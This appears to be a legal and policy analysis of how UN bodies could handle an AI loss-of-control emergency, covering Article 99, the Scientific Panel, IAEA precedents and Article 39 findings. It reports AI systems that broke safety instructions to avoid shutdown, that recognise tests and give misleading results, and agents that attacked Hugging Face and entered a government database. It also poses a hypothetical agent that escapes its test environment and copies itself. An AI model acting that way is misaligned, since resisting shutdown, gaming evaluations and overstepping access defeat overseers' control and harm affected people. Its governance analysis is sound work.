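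The Secretary-General does not have to wait for all of this. He could report the harm as fact, say that a common cause appeared likely, and ask the host state to tell the Council whether the company could still shut the system down. The Council would also learn something if the host state refused to answer.

Evidence from a whistleblower would be difficult for the Secretary-General to use. *Keeping Watch for Peace*, a study of UN fact-finding, argues that he must avoid even appearing to conceal how he gathers information, while keeping confidential material safe. He could say that a company employee had supplied the AI system's logs without naming the person, and ask independent engineers to check them before he relied on them. Even a day's delay could be harmful while the system was still running.

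### Quiet means first, and the cost of a warning

Beginning privately makes sense because the company and the host state would have the best chance of stopping the system, and a public accusation could make them worry more about blame than about helping. If hospitals had not yet fixed the weakness the system exploited, an announcement might also reveal it to criminals.

The Secretary-General can raise a matter privately by calling the leaders concerned, speaking to Council members at their monthly lunch with him, or having an official brief them under "any other business". He can also write to the Council without citing Article 99, as Guterres did in 2017 when the Myanmar military's violence was driving Rohingya people into Bangladesh. His letter led to the Council's first public briefing on Myanmar since 2009 and a presidential statement that November, but members remained divided over anything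 stronger.

Quiet warnings have a mixed record at best. In November 2010 the United Kingdom started regular "horizon-scanning" briefings, in which the UN's political chief could raise any worrying situation, even one not on the Council's agenda. Some Council members and some of the countries under discussion objected, and the briefings ended after December 2013. On Sri Lanka, the Secretary-General briefed the Council once in an informal setting and never used Article 99. An internal UN review later recommended that he use it more regularly and explicitly. Critics have also complained that the Secretary-General at the time did not use Article 99 on Rwanda before the 1994 genocide.

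In the hypothetical case, private calls should therefore have a deadline, probably within hours. The Secretary-General could have the letter ready and tell the host state when he intended to send it. This would give the host state a chance to cooperate without letting it delay the letter indefinitely.

A premature letter would do harm. If the company regained control that evening, the host state would accuse the Secretary-General of spreading panic, and governments that already regard talk of existential risk as ideological would cite the episode for years. They might then dismiss the next warning, even if it concerned a more serious emergency. A Secretary-General who wants a second term also has a personal reason not to anger a permanent member.

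An ignored warning shows developers and their governments that even the Secretary-General's most serious step can pass without consequences. It also weakens Article 99, whose force comes largely from how rarely it is used. Still, staying silent would do more harm if the AI system really is spreading. The Secretary-General can apologise for a false alarm, but a loss of control that goes on too long may be irreversible.

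### The Emergency Platform

Guterres tried to create another option in his 2021 report *Our Common Agenda*, which proposed an Emergency Platform for crises that hit many countries and sectors at once. A March 2023 policy brief described the platform as a set of agreed procedures for bringing together governments, UN agencies, companies and others, with no permanent staff or building. The possible triggers included large-scale disruption in cyberspace, which would cover the hypothetical emergency quite well.

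The idea is attractive for AI because the company and the server operators could take part directly, and the Secretary-General could convene everyone without a Council vote. But governments that worried about an unelected official declaring global emergencies had reason to object.

States agreed to much less in the Pact for the Future, which they adopted in September 2024. They recognised the need for a better-coordinated response to "complex global shocks" and asked the Secretary-General to consider ways to strengthen the UN's role, within existing authorities and in consultation with member states. They did not give him a new power to activate a platform. As before, he can invite companies and governments to an emergency call, but they do not have to join or share anything.

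### Who will hold the office

There may soon be no Secretary-General to invoke Article 99. António Guterres's term ends on 31 December 2026, and in early December the Council had not yet agreed on a successor to recommend to the General Assembly.

Council members held their tenth straw poll, a secret test of support, on 30 November. According to leaked results in Xinhua's *UN Security Council holds 10th straw poll on secretary-general candidates* (2026), Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led, with eleven members encouraging her candidacy and four discouraging it. Two of the four were permanent members, and either could veto her. Lana Nusseibeh of the United Arab Emirates had eight votes for and five against, but only one of the five came from a permanent member, down from three in the previous poll, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). The US ambassador,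 Mike Waltz, said all fifteen members wanted a decision this year but might have to make "contingency plans". Some diplomats speculated that a UN under-secretary-general could run the organisation as a caretaker.

The Charter does not mention an acting Secretary-General. After Hammarskjöld died in September 1961, the post was empty for about six weeks before the Assembly, on the Council's recommendation, appointed U Thant to fill it temporarily. A caretaker without such an appointment could keep the UN's offices running, but a host state that disliked a letter under Article 99 could easily argue that the caretaker had no right to send it. If an AI emergency came in January with the post still empty, the affected states would do better to write under Article 35 or have a Council member request the meeting.

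## Who would supply the facts: the Scientific Panel, the Global Dialogue and the Council

A government that brought an AI emergency to the Council would need someone to establish what the system had done and whether its developer could still stop it. The UN body best qualified to help is the Scientific Panel, which the General Assembly created on 26 August 2025 along with the Global Dialogue. The Panel has written a useful account of the attack on Hugging Face. But it has no inspectors and no formal route to the Council, and it is not allowed to study military AI.

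### What the General Assembly created

The UN General Assembly set the terms for the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), which it adopted without a vote. The Panel has 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. The Secretary-General runs an open call and recommends a list of candidates, and the Assembly appoints the members. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, none may work for the UN, and all must disclose conflicts of interest.

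The Panel's 40 members were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates, according to *UN Scientists Warn AI Could Cause 'Catastrophic Harm'* (Shein, 2026). The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. The Panel still includes two Americans, along with two Chinese members and one each from France, Russia and the United Kingdom. This makes it harder for a permanent member of the Council to dismiss a finding as the work of its rivals. But Panel members do not speak for their governments, and no government has to accept what its nationals have signed.

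The Panel assesses existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts. It must publish one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add thematic briefs whenever it thinks them necessary. It presents the annual report at the Global Dialogue, and its co-chairs can update the General Assembly up to twice a year.

The Global Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society for up to two days a year, alternating between Geneva and New York. Its two co-chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country, write a summary, but the meeting makes no binding decisions. The co-chairs of the 2027 session must also consult governments and try to agree "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance. These will feed into a review of the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement in which states first promised to create the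 Panel and the Dialogue. States may also decide whether the two bodies continue during that review, which takes place in the General Assembly session that opens in September 2027.

The General Assembly gave the Panel and the Dialogue no new money. The Secretary-General has to support them from existing resources, and the Assembly encouraged states, foundations and private companies to make voluntary, publicly disclosed contributions. Disclosure helps, but the Panel might have to judge an AI company's conduct, so it would do better not to depend on the industry's donations.

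### What they had produced by December 2026

The *Preliminary Report* of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) came out on 1 July and covered seven fields, from the economy to child safety. It found that people lack reliable methods for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. There is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and evidence of violations is accumulating. In laboratory tests, some systems had broken safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

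The Panel also warned that leading systems are getting better at recognising when someone is testing them and at producing misleading results. For anyone investigating on the Council's behalf, a developer's record of successful safety tests would therefore be much weaker evidence than it looked.

The Panel also found that testing agents one at a time cannot reveal the risks that arise when many interact. Eight days after the report came out, OpenAI's agents began an attack on Hugging Face in which hundreds of them took part. The Panel had been right about the type of danger, but its warning was too general to help anyone prevent this attack. It called the underlying difficulty an "evidence dilemma": policymakers need evidence before they act, but may get it too late.

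Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the definition of AI in the Panel's report leaves out the people who develop and train the systems. He acknowledged that elsewhere in the report the Panel traced harm mainly to design and deployment decisions. His criticism matters more in the Council than in a scientific journal, because the Council can only give instructions to states, and it needs to know which developer was responsible before it can work out which state to address.

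The UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the first full session of the Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports more than 3,000 participants and delegations from 163 countries. *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit*, from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives higher figures of over 4,200 participants and more than 170 countries.

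The Dialogue's programme, published in eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, set aside an hour for the Panel's report, followed by high-level sessions on harnessing AI's benefits for all. The main outcome was the co-chairs' summary. CADE lists its recurring themes as unequal access to AI, capacity and infrastructure, human rights, children and international cooperation, and does not include loss of control. The Dialogue closed two days before the attack on Hugging Face began and does not meet again until May 2027.

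The Panel was able to move faster on the Hugging Face incident. It published its first thematic brief, on that incident, on 21 September, two days before the Council's meeting on AI safety. In the press release for the brief, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, 2026), Yoshua Bengio said the risk of losing control comes from three conditions: an agent has a misaligned goal, it is capable of pursuing that goal, and its environment allows it to. He said all three had come together that summer in a real system.

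*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, reports that the agents' misbehaviour began in May, well before the attack on Hugging Face, and that no human directed the individual steps.

The Panel offered two readings of these events. The more ordinary one is that people neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are falling behind capabilities. The more serious one is that current training methods can give agents aims that nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide it. The second reading would give governments a much better reason to act together, because a company can fix poor isolation by itself, but a flaw in the training methods would probably affect its competitors too. The incident fits both readings, and the Panel did not claim that it showed which was right.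 The Panel also declined to estimate the probability or timing of a severe loss of control, and added that this uncertainty is not evidence that the systems will stay controllable.

### Where the chain breaks

Broadly, the Panel assesses the evidence, the Dialogue gives every government a chance to discuss it, and the Council can impose obligations based on a conclusion. But the General Assembly did not design the three to work together in an emergency.

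Military AI is outside the Panel's remit. In a June 2025 draft published by the UN (2025), states said only that the resolution itself focused on the non-military domain. In the July draft, also published by the UN, they extended the limit to the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue, and the final text keeps that extension. It appears in the preamble, which usually carries less legal weight than the numbered paragraphs, but the Panel has treated it as an explicit limit. The Panel left out autonomous weapons and the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies where this concerns the military.

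The limit would cause trouble in an emergency like the hypothetical one in which a runaway system disrupts hospitals and a government suspects the host state's military. The Panel could study a commercial system, but it would have great difficulty saying whether a military had been using it. A host state could also argue that an investigation had to stop because its armed forces were a customer of the developer. The Assembly has a separate process for military AI, but Security Council Report says discussion there is still at an early stage.

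Reporting to the Council is easier to arrange. The Panel has no formal duty or right to do it, but the resolution doesn't forbid it, and Bengio briefed the Council in September because France invited him. A Secretary-General could also attach one of the Panel's briefs to a letter under Article 99. Either route depends on somebody choosing to use it. The UN has struggled before to connect the work of the Council and the Assembly. In 2005 the Secretary-General recommended a small committee to examine how the two could work together on small arms, but Security Council Report notes that states never set it up.

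The Panel can issue urgent warnings, within limits. It can publish a thematic brief without anyone's permission, and it released the September one as an "advance unedited version" so that it would be out in time for the General Assembly's busiest week. The brief still came ten weeks after the attack ended, which is quick for a scientific assessment but far too slow when a system is still spreading. The Panel also has no agreed threshold for an alert, and its mandate is to analyse existing research, which would not exist in the first hours of an emergency.

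The most serious gap is access to data, because the resolution does not require companies or states to give the Panel anything. The Panel's September brief drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research and an investigation by METR, which also cannot compel companies to hand over records. Relying on voluntary disclosure worked reasonably well in that case because the victim was a technology company that kept its own logs and wanted to talk. If a developer lost control of a system on its own servers and there was no outside victim, it could withhold the facts from the Panel for as long as its government allowed.

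### Five gaps and an informal group

In its paper judging the Council unprepared for AI, the Center on International Cooperation identifies five gaps and proposes filling them mostly by adapting what the Council already has.

1. The Council lacks structured access to technical expertise on AI. Recurring briefings would cost little and would make members less dependent on whichever experts a president chose to invite. But a briefing on a fixed schedule is of limited use in an emergency, and when members negotiated their 2024 statement on science they apparently would not keep even a reference to expert advice.

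2. Members do not consistently consider AI in their work on particular countries. Adding it to the analysis they already receive would need no new agenda item. It would help in wars the Council is following, but the United States and China are unlikely to let their own laboratories become a subject of such analysis.

3. Existing mechanisms struggle to establish who is responsible for AI-enabled harm. The Center would make more use of expert bodies to monitor violations that involve technology. The Council's sanctions experts already trace weapons and supply routes, so this is a natural extension of their work. They look for culprits, however, and a loss of control might have none.

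4. The Council has not worked out how AI bears on findings of a threat to the peace under Article 39. An agreed view would save argument in a crisis. The danger is that members would agree on a list of familiar misuses, and a government could later point out that an accident was not on it.

5. The Council has fallen behind the wider UN in using AI for its own work. The Center considers AI tools for conflict prevention and peace operations a less contested place to begin. They might make diplomats more familiar with the technology, but they would do nothing to help anyone stop a runaway system.

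The Center concludes that the Council mostly has the tools to deal with AI but lacks the political will to adapt them. This is convincing for AI in armed conflict, where the Council already has missions, sanctions committees and investigators, but less so for loss of control over AI, because even a united Council would have no experts of its own to examine a frontier model.

Security Council Report proposed a more specific remedy in March 2026, an Informal Expert Group on Technology, Peace and Security. One or more members could start it with broad support from others, without a resolution or full consensus. The United Kingdom created a similar group on the protection of civilians in 2009, and Germany and other members launched one on climate in 2020. The civilian-protection group meets mainly before the Council renews a mission's mandate. UN officials brief it on the dangers to civilians,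 and members discuss their options without negotiating.

The technology group would work much the same way. It could also meet after a significant incident or look ahead to new risks, and its chairs could circulate a summary without attributing views to governments. Its great advantage is that no single member can veto it. Security Council Report also argues for a broad subject because one incident, such as a cyberattack on a power grid, can affect civilians, sanctions and peacekeepers at once, while each existing body looks only at its own part.

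Participation is voluntary, though, and the group's discussions would not represent the Council's agreed position, so the host state could stay away and later say it had accepted nothing. The proposal also focuses on malicious uses of technology, and its list of possible contributors includes UN offices, civil society and companies but not the Scientific Panel. The group that began meeting in November 2026 could fix this fairly easily by inviting the Panel's co-chairs and agreeing in advance whom to call after an incident.

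Such a group might get some information from developers. In October 2021, Kenya and the UN's genocide-prevention office held a closed Arria-formula meeting on hate speech with companies including Facebook, TikTok and Twitter. Security Council Report thinks the companies were probably more candid there than they would have been in public. The same format could suit an AI company willing to describe a failure, but it would not help if the company refused to attend.

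Security Council Report suggests that Council members make voluntary commitments to maintain attention to AI when the presidency changes. Ireland, Kenya and Mexico made such commitments on women, peace and security in 2021, promising to prioritize the subject during their consecutive presidencies. More than 20 current and former Council members later endorsed the commitments, although governments have carried them out unevenly. Members interested in AI could similarly hold annual debates and leave handover notes for the next president. This would partly address the long gaps between meetings but would not produce new evidence about AI systems.

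### What the nuclear inspectors had in 2006

Guterres's early proposal for an AI agency drew on the IAEA, whose inspectors' findings can lead to binding Council measures. Under the IAEA's statute, inspectors report a breach to the Director General, who passes the report to the agency's 35-member Board of Governors. If the Board finds that a state has not complied with its obligations, it must report this to the Council, which then decides for itself what to do.

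Iran is the best-known case. In August 2002, an Iranian opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites at Natanz and Arak. IAEA inspectors visited the following February and later established that Iran had concealed nuclear work for about 18 years. The Board delayed a formal finding while France, Germany and the United Kingdom negotiated with Iran. Iran agreed to suspend enriching uranium, a step towards either reactor fuel or a bomb, but the talks broke down in 2005.

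| Date | Body | Decision | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2005 | IAEA Board | Found Iran in non-compliance, without yet reporting it to the Council | 22 for, 1 against, 12 abstentions |
| 4 February 2006 | IAEA Board | Asked the Director General to report the case to the Council | 27 for, 3 against, 5 abstentions |
| 29 March 2006 | Security Council | Presidential statement calling on Iran to suspend enrichment | No vote; all members agreed |
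| 31 July 2006 | Security Council | Resolution 1696, demanding suspension by 31 August | 14 for, 1 against |
| 23 December 2006 | Security Council | Resolution 1737, imposing sanctions | 15 for |

China and Russia abstained in September 2005 but voted to report Iran to the Council in February 2006, after Iran had resumed enrichment work. The inspectors' reports gave all the governments the same facts to argue about, though the political disagreement remained. Iran kept enriching uranium despite the sanctions and accepted detailed limits only in 2015.

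The process was slow. The first sanctions came more than four years after the opposition group's disclosure and almost eleven months after the Board's February vote. A referral also doesn't guarantee that the Council will act. The Board reported North Korea to the Council in February 2003, but the Council adopted no resolution on the country until North Korea tested missiles in July 2006.

An AI version of the Iranian case would lack several things that made the original possible. Iran had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted a safeguards agreement, so the Board could compare its conduct with specific promises. No treaty requires a state to keep frontier AI under control, so a government would have no comparable promise to break. The IAEA also had a legal basis for its inspections, while the Scientific Panel has to rely on what companies choose to disclose. Inspectors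 in Iran could take samples and measure nuclear material, but AI investigators would have to judge how a system might behave in untested conditions, and the system might behave differently because they were testing it.

The IAEA's Board can find a state in breach by majority vote, and no country has a veto there, so no single permanent member could have stopped the case from reaching the Council. The Scientific Panel is independent, but it cannot make a legal finding that the Council must receive. Governments take part in the Global Dialogue, but they cannot vote there on whether one of them has broken a rule.

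States could create most of these things, although it would probably take years. The distribution of power would be much harder to reproduce. The five permanent members are also the five states that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises as having nuclear weapons, and the treaty does not require them to accept the inspections it imposes on everyone else. In 2006, they were judging a country with no veto. Inspectors of frontier AI would have to start in the United States and China, and either could veto any action the Council proposed in response to the findings.

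## Whether advanced AI could be found a threat to the peace under Article 39

The Security Council cannot order anything about an AI system, however good its evidence, until it makes a finding under Article 39 of the UN Charter, most likely that the system is a threat to the peace. The law would probably allow such a finding about a serious emergency already under way, but it is much less certain that it would allow one about a danger that has not yet appeared.

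### The three findings

Under Article 39, the Council decides whether an act of aggression, a breach of the peace or a threat to the peace exists, and can then recommend or order a response. The Charter defines none of these terms. De Souza Dias explains in *Applying Chapters VI and VII of the Charter of the United Nations* (2021), a paper for the UN's disarmament research institute, that they differ mainly in severity, including the scale of the harm and how close the situation has come to violence.

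An act of aggression is usually a serious use of military force by one state against another, such as an invasion or a bombardment. The Council has seldom found a breach of the peace, and each time it was responding to fighting, as in the Falklands in 1982 and after Iraq invaded Kuwait in 1990. A threat to the peace is the widest of Article 39's three categories because it can exist before any fighting starts.

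An AI system that its developer cannot stop would more likely count as a threat to the peace than as an act of aggression, because aggression implies that somebody decided to attack. If a government bombed a data centre in another country because it blamed that country for the system's behaviour, the bombing could be an act of aggression.

The Council does not always state its Article 39 finding explicitly. Resolution 1737, which imposed sanctions on Iran in 2006, invoked Chapter VII and mentioned proliferation risks but never called Iran's nuclear programme a threat to the peace. Members who disagreed about what to call an AI emergency could use similar wording.

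### What the Council has treated as a threat

The Council has found threats to the peace without armed force between states, a hostile government or a violation of international law.

The Security Council has treated some civil wars as threats to the peace, although international law does not forbid civil war as such and the fighting may stay inside one country. Civil wars can drive refugees across borders or draw in neighbouring countries. The *Decision on the Defence Motion for Interlocutory Appeal on Jurisdiction* (1995), known as the Tadić decision, from the war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), cites Congo, Liberia and Somalia as examples of the Council's practice. It treats UN members' general acceptance of this practice as evidence of what Article 39 means. By that reasoning, the meaning of the article can widen as the Council's practice does.

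The Council can find a threat to the peace without identifying a hostile state. In Resolution 1373, adopted seventeen days after the attacks of 11 September 2001, it described any act of international terrorism as a threat to international peace and security, without blaming any government.

The Council has treated weapons proliferation as a threat to the peace even without violence or a broken rule. After India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, it condemned the tests and reaffirmed that the spread of weapons of mass destruction threatens peace, although neither country had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It made a similar finding under Chapter VII in Resolution 1540 of 2004. A government could likewise obey the few international rules on AI and still have a threat to the peace on its territory.

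De Souza Dias also lists drug trafficking, small arms, food crises and piracy, and the Council has used similar language about epidemics. The piracy example is narrower than it looks, because the Council's resolutions called the situation in Somalia the threat and described piracy off the coast as making it worse. Members could add AI-guided drones to an existing finding about a war in the same way, but a laboratory accident in a peaceful country would need a new finding.

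Even the Council's broadest findings have had some connection to physical harm. De Souza Dias concludes from the Council's practice that a threat to the peace should have at least an indirect link to armed conflict, violent confrontation or material harm to people, objects or the environment. Damage to data alone might not qualify, although she expects this to change as governments and businesses depend more on software.

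### How far the law limits the Council

Lawyers disagree about whether anything besides votes limits the Council's findings under Article 39. *COVID-19 and the Scope of the UN Security Council's Mandate* (Pobjie 2021) quotes the legal theorist Hans Kelsen, who wrote in 1950 that the decision was "completely within the discretion of the Security Council". Nigel White, writing in 1997, thought the Charter's categories were often merely labels reflecting the political climate among the members. Gabriël Oosthuizen went further in 1999, arguing that international law sets no limits on the Council's enforcement powers, though he presented himself in the article's title as playing devil's advocate.

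In *Interpretation of Article 39 of the UN Charter (Threat to the Peace)*, De la Serna Galván (2011) rejects Oosthuizen's view. She argues that the Council must interpret "threat to the peace" as it would any treaty term, in good faith and in the light of the Charter's purposes.

The Tadić decision gave this position important judicial support. Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb accused of war crimes, argued that the Council had no power to create the ICTY, the court trying him. The trial judges declined to rule on this. According to an ICTY summary, the appeal judges held that they could assess whether Council action was lawful when they needed to establish their own authority. They then rejected his argument. They described a threat to the peace as "more of a political concept" than aggression, but said that the Council's discretion had to stay within the Purposes and Principles of the Charter.

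This limit constrains the Council less than it seems to. The judges did not have to apply it, because there was plainly a war in the former Yugoslavia and Tadić no longer disputed that it threatened the peace. They also accepted that the wider the Council's discretion, the less a court can review, and they had in mind mainly the review of decisions that manifestly contradict the Charter.

The Charter's first purpose is to maintain peace, so a sincere finding about a dangerous AI system would almost certainly be lawful, though one meant to damage a rival's AI industry might not be. Such a finding could also conflict with the principle that states are equal if the Council condemned laboratories in one country for work that others did freely elsewhere. But the Council has often been selective, and no court has struck down a finding for that reason.

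The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, has been cautious about reviewing the Council's decisions. In its 1971 opinion on Namibia, it said that it had no power of judicial review over the decisions of UN bodies, but it still considered the objections to those decisions. In 1992 Libya asked the Court to protect it from measures over the bombing of an airliner above Lockerbie, Scotland. It argued that a treaty let it try the two suspects itself instead of handing them over. The Court refused at that early stage of the case, because states must carry out the Council's decisions and the Charter takes priority over other treaties.

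A government or company that wanted to challenge a finding about AI would therefore have no obvious court to go to. European courts have ruled against governments that applied Council sanctions to people without a fair hearing, but those cases did not depend on whether there was a threat to the peace.

The voting rules are the stronger limit in practice. A column in The National (2026) complained that if a threat is whatever the permanent members agree to call one, Article 39 works "less as a legal standard than as a voting outcome". That fairly describes who decides, but precedents still matter because a government can more easily persuade others, and justify its own vote, when a proposal resembles something the Council has done before.

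### The milder finding in Article 34

Under Article 34, the Security Council can investigate a dispute, or a situation that might cause international friction, and make the milder finding that it is likely to endanger peace if it continues. Pobjie thinks a threat to the peace requires damage to be both more likely and greater, though she accepts that the choice between the two findings is primarily political.

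| | Article 34 | Threat to the peace under Article 39 |
|---|---|---|
| What the Council asks | Is the dispute or situation likely to endanger peace if it continues? | Does a threat to the peace exist? |
| Whether the subject can be general | No, according to de Souza Dias | Yes, according to de Souza Dias |
| What can follow | Recommendations under Chapter VI | Recommendations, or binding measures under Chapter VII |
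| Whether a permanent member can veto it | Yes | Yes |

De Souza Dias thinks that ransomware in general (software that locks a victim's data until someone pays) is unlikely to count as a "situation" under Article 34, but that one incident or a series of them would. On the second row, then, the Council could investigate a particular group of rogue AI agents under Article 34, while a general danger from AI might, oddly, fit only the more serious finding of a threat to the peace under Article 39.

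The Council's wording makes the distinction harder to follow. In its resolutions on Somalia in 1992 and Rwanda in 1994, the Council referred to a "threat to international peace and security", which is not quite the phrase in Article 39, and then used Chapter VII. In 2020 it used milder language, describing COVID-19 as "likely to endanger" peace and security. Pobjie suggests that members may sometimes leave the wording ambiguous on purpose when they cannot agree.

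She also offers a way around Article 39. In her view, Article 24, which gives the Council its main responsibility for peace, lets it make binding decisions about dangers that fall short of a threat to the peace. If she is right, the Council could impose duties concerning AI without first finding such a threat. Governments that want to keep the Council's binding powers narrow would dispute her reading.

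The Council can find a threat to the peace under Article 39 without first investigating under Article 34. The Charter's drafters dropped a proposal that would have allowed such a finding only after efforts to settle the dispute had failed, because it would have restricted the Council. Members could skip an investigation in an emergency, but one would make more sense when the facts were unclear. A host state might also accept an investigation more readily than a finding, because an investigation involves no accusation.

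### From cyber operations to AI

Few lawyers have written about how Article 39 applies to AI. The Center on International Cooperation calls the question "underdeveloped" and lists this among the five gaps it identifies in the Council. It argues that governments designed the Council to respond to identifiable actors and conduct traceable to them, while AI often hides both. This difficulty matters more for sanctions than for a finding under Article 39, because only sanctions need a target.

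Writing on cyber operations is the closest guide, although de Souza Dias found in 2021 that the Charter, UN practice and the literature offered little help there either. She tentatively argues that cyberattacks on healthcare, ransomware, and attacks that exploit flaws in widely used software could, at least in theory, be threats to the peace.

One of de Souza Dias's examples is NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that hit Ukraine's main airport and state banks and forced staff at the Chernobyl nuclear plant to monitor radiation manually. The Council did not find it a threat to the peace. De Souza Dias notes that the most serious cyber operations had implicated at least one permanent member. She also questions whether the Council should make such findings if they would politicise or militarise the subject further.

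### A contained laboratory incident

Suppose an AI agent escapes a test environment and copies itself to other machines in the same company. Engineers shut it down that evening, and it harms nobody outside the company. To find a threat to the peace, the Council would have to conclude that the incident endangered other countries even though it was over.

North Korea provides the best precedent. In October 2006, after it announced that it would conduct a nuclear test, the Council stated that a test "would represent a clear threat to international peace and security". An underground test in North Korea was unlikely to injure anyone abroad, but it would show what weapons the country had and how little it cared about the Council's demands. A contained AI incident could also reveal something dangerous, such as a flaw in a training method that other developers use.

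But the Council would then be making a finding about the training method, with the incident as evidence, and this is the weakest part of the argument. The Council would need reason to believe that a similar failure was likely and that the next developer might not contain it. The case also differs from that of North Korea, which was building a weapon in defiance of its neighbours, whereas the company had an accident and dealt with it.

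Article 34 would be little help, because an incident that stays inside one company is unlikely to cause friction between states. The article would fit better if the system had crossed a border, as OpenAI's agent did when it entered an Australian government database. But Australia and the United States are close allies and would hardly need the Council to discuss such an incident.

### The hypothetical emergency

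The case for finding a threat to the peace is much stronger in the hypothetical emergency, in which a runaway agent system disrupts hospitals in four countries and one government suspects the host state's military. The Council would have to find that the disruption endangered lives across borders or could lead to conflict, but it could do so without deciding who was to blame or whether anyone intended the harm.

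The danger to patients would provide the link to material harm that de Souza Dias looks for, even though the system had only locked records. Severity would be harder to argue, because criminals have disrupted hospitals with ransomware for years and Council members have discussed the problem without finding a threat to the peace. Supporters of a finding would need to explain why this case was worse. Their best argument would be that nobody could end it by paying a ransom or arresting a gang, but they would need proof that the developer had lost control.

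A finding that covered both the AI system and the risk of retaliation would be better than one that relied on retaliation alone. Members might prefer the narrower finding, since a possible war between two states is the most traditional kind of threat. But it would treat the government that might retaliate as the source of the danger, and the Council's measures might restrain that government while the AI system kept running.

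### A state that refuses to restrain a dangerous project

A government might also refuse to stop a company from releasing a system that foreign experts considered uncontrollable. To treat this as a threat to the peace, the Council would have to find that the release carried a serious risk of harm abroad and that the government's refusal made that harm more likely.

The Security Council has treated refusals as threats before. In January 1992 it urged Libya to respond to requests from the United States, the United Kingdom and France about the bombing of two airliners, one over Lockerbie. Two months later, in Resolution 748, it found that Libya's failure to respond fully and to renounce terrorism was a threat to international peace and security, and imposed sanctions. In 1999 it made a similar finding about the Taliban, who had ignored its demand to stop sheltering terrorists.

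Members could follow the same steps with AI. They would first ask the government to halt the project or show that it was safe, and if it did neither, they could base their finding on that refusal. This would be more practical because anyone can verify the refusal, while very few people can judge how an unreleased system would behave.

General international law offers some support. In a 1949 case about mines in the Corfu Channel, the International Court of Justice held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory for acts that violate the rights of other states. De Souza Dias applies this idea to the SolarWinds hack, which the United States blamed on Russia. She argues that even if Russia had nothing to do with the hack, the two countries could have a dispute about whether Russia had failed to prevent it. A government hosting an AI company would reply that the company had not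 yet violated anyone's rights.

The evidence of danger is the weakest part of this case. The findings about Libya and the Taliban came after bombings that had killed hundreds of people. A finding about advanced AI would rest on a forecast of harm, and even the Scientific Panel has declined to estimate the probability of a severe loss of control. Rival governments would also have commercial reasons to call a project uncontrollable, so the Council would need experts whom both sides trusted.

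### Can a general and future danger be a threat?

A threat always concerns something that has not fully happened, and the Charter's first purpose includes the "prevention and removal of threats to the peace". NUS Centre for International Law's *Remembering Peace in a Time of War* takes this to mean that the Council should be proactive as well as reactive. The 2006 statement on North Korea concerned a test that had not yet happened, but the test took place only three days later.

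It is less clear how far ahead the Council may look. De Souza Dias thinks the word "threat" implies imminent harm, and Pobjie's reading also requires a fairly high likelihood. But Security Council Report points out that the security risks of new technologies may become apparent only after they are in wide use, when the risks may be harder to contain. This is a good reason to act early, but it does not show that a threat already exists, as Article 39 requires.

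Supporters of a finding could answer that the threat lies in conditions that already exist. Developers are building agents that sometimes act against their instructions, and nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems. This is probably the best legal argument, because it replaces a prediction with a claim about the present that the Council can check. Members would still have to decide how likely those conditions are to cause a disaster.

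Lawyers have disagreed more about whether a threat can be general. According to de la Serna Galván, the Council had found threats only in specific situations and territories until Resolution 1373 treated terrorism as an abstract phenomenon. This slightly overstates the change. A presidential statement of January 1992 had already called the proliferation of all weapons of mass destruction a threat, though it imposed no duties.

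Several scholars she discusses think the Council went too far. Matthew Happold holds that it can respond only to particular situations or conduct. Björn Elberling observes that the measures listed in Article 41 all deal with concrete situations, and Nicolas Angelet accepts the Council as an enforcer of law but not as a legislator. Jochen Frowein and Nico Krisch, writing in a leading commentary on the Charter, thought general rule-making might exceed the Council's police function, according to a review titled *The Charter of the United Nations*. The reviewer agreed.

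These objections mainly concern the duties the Council imposed on every state, and they have less force against a general finding alone. Practice has also moved toward accepting general findings. The Council adopted Resolutions 1373 and 1540 unanimously, most governments have reported to it on how they carry them out, and de Souza Dias describes threats to the peace as "specific or general". By the reasoning in the Tadić decision, such wide acceptance is evidence of what Article 39 now means.

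The Council can therefore treat a general danger or a future one as a threat to the peace. This is harder when the danger is both general and future, and has not yet caused a disaster. The Council adopted Resolution 1373 after the September 11 attacks had killed almost 3,000 people. Resolution 1540 is a closer precedent because no terrorist group had ever used a nuclear weapon, but everyone knew from Hiroshima what such a weapon would do. Nobody has comparable knowledge of what a severe loss of control over AI would look like.

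### Frontier AI development as such

To call frontier AI development itself a threat, the Council would have to find that building the most capable systems endangers peace, whoever builds them and however careful they are. That finding would be far too broad, because most uses of frontier AI are lawful and many are beneficial, whereas no government openly defends terrorism and few defend the spread of nuclear weapons. Shang and Tan reported that even the British foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, who called for stronger safeguards at the Council's September 2026 meeting, spoke of the enormous benefits AI could bring under proper regulation.

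Resolution 1540 is also a discouraging precedent. It called the spread of weapons a threat but did not restrict the permanent members' own arsenals. If those members took the same approach to AI, they would probably call its misuse by terrorists and criminals a threat and say nothing about laboratories in their own countries.

Governments can regulate a dangerous technology without the Security Council finding it a threat to the peace. When Secretary-General Guterres called for AI companies to be accountable in November 2026, he compared AI with aviation, medicine and nuclear energy, according to Xinhua. All three have strict safety rules, and the Council never had to make such a finding about any of them.

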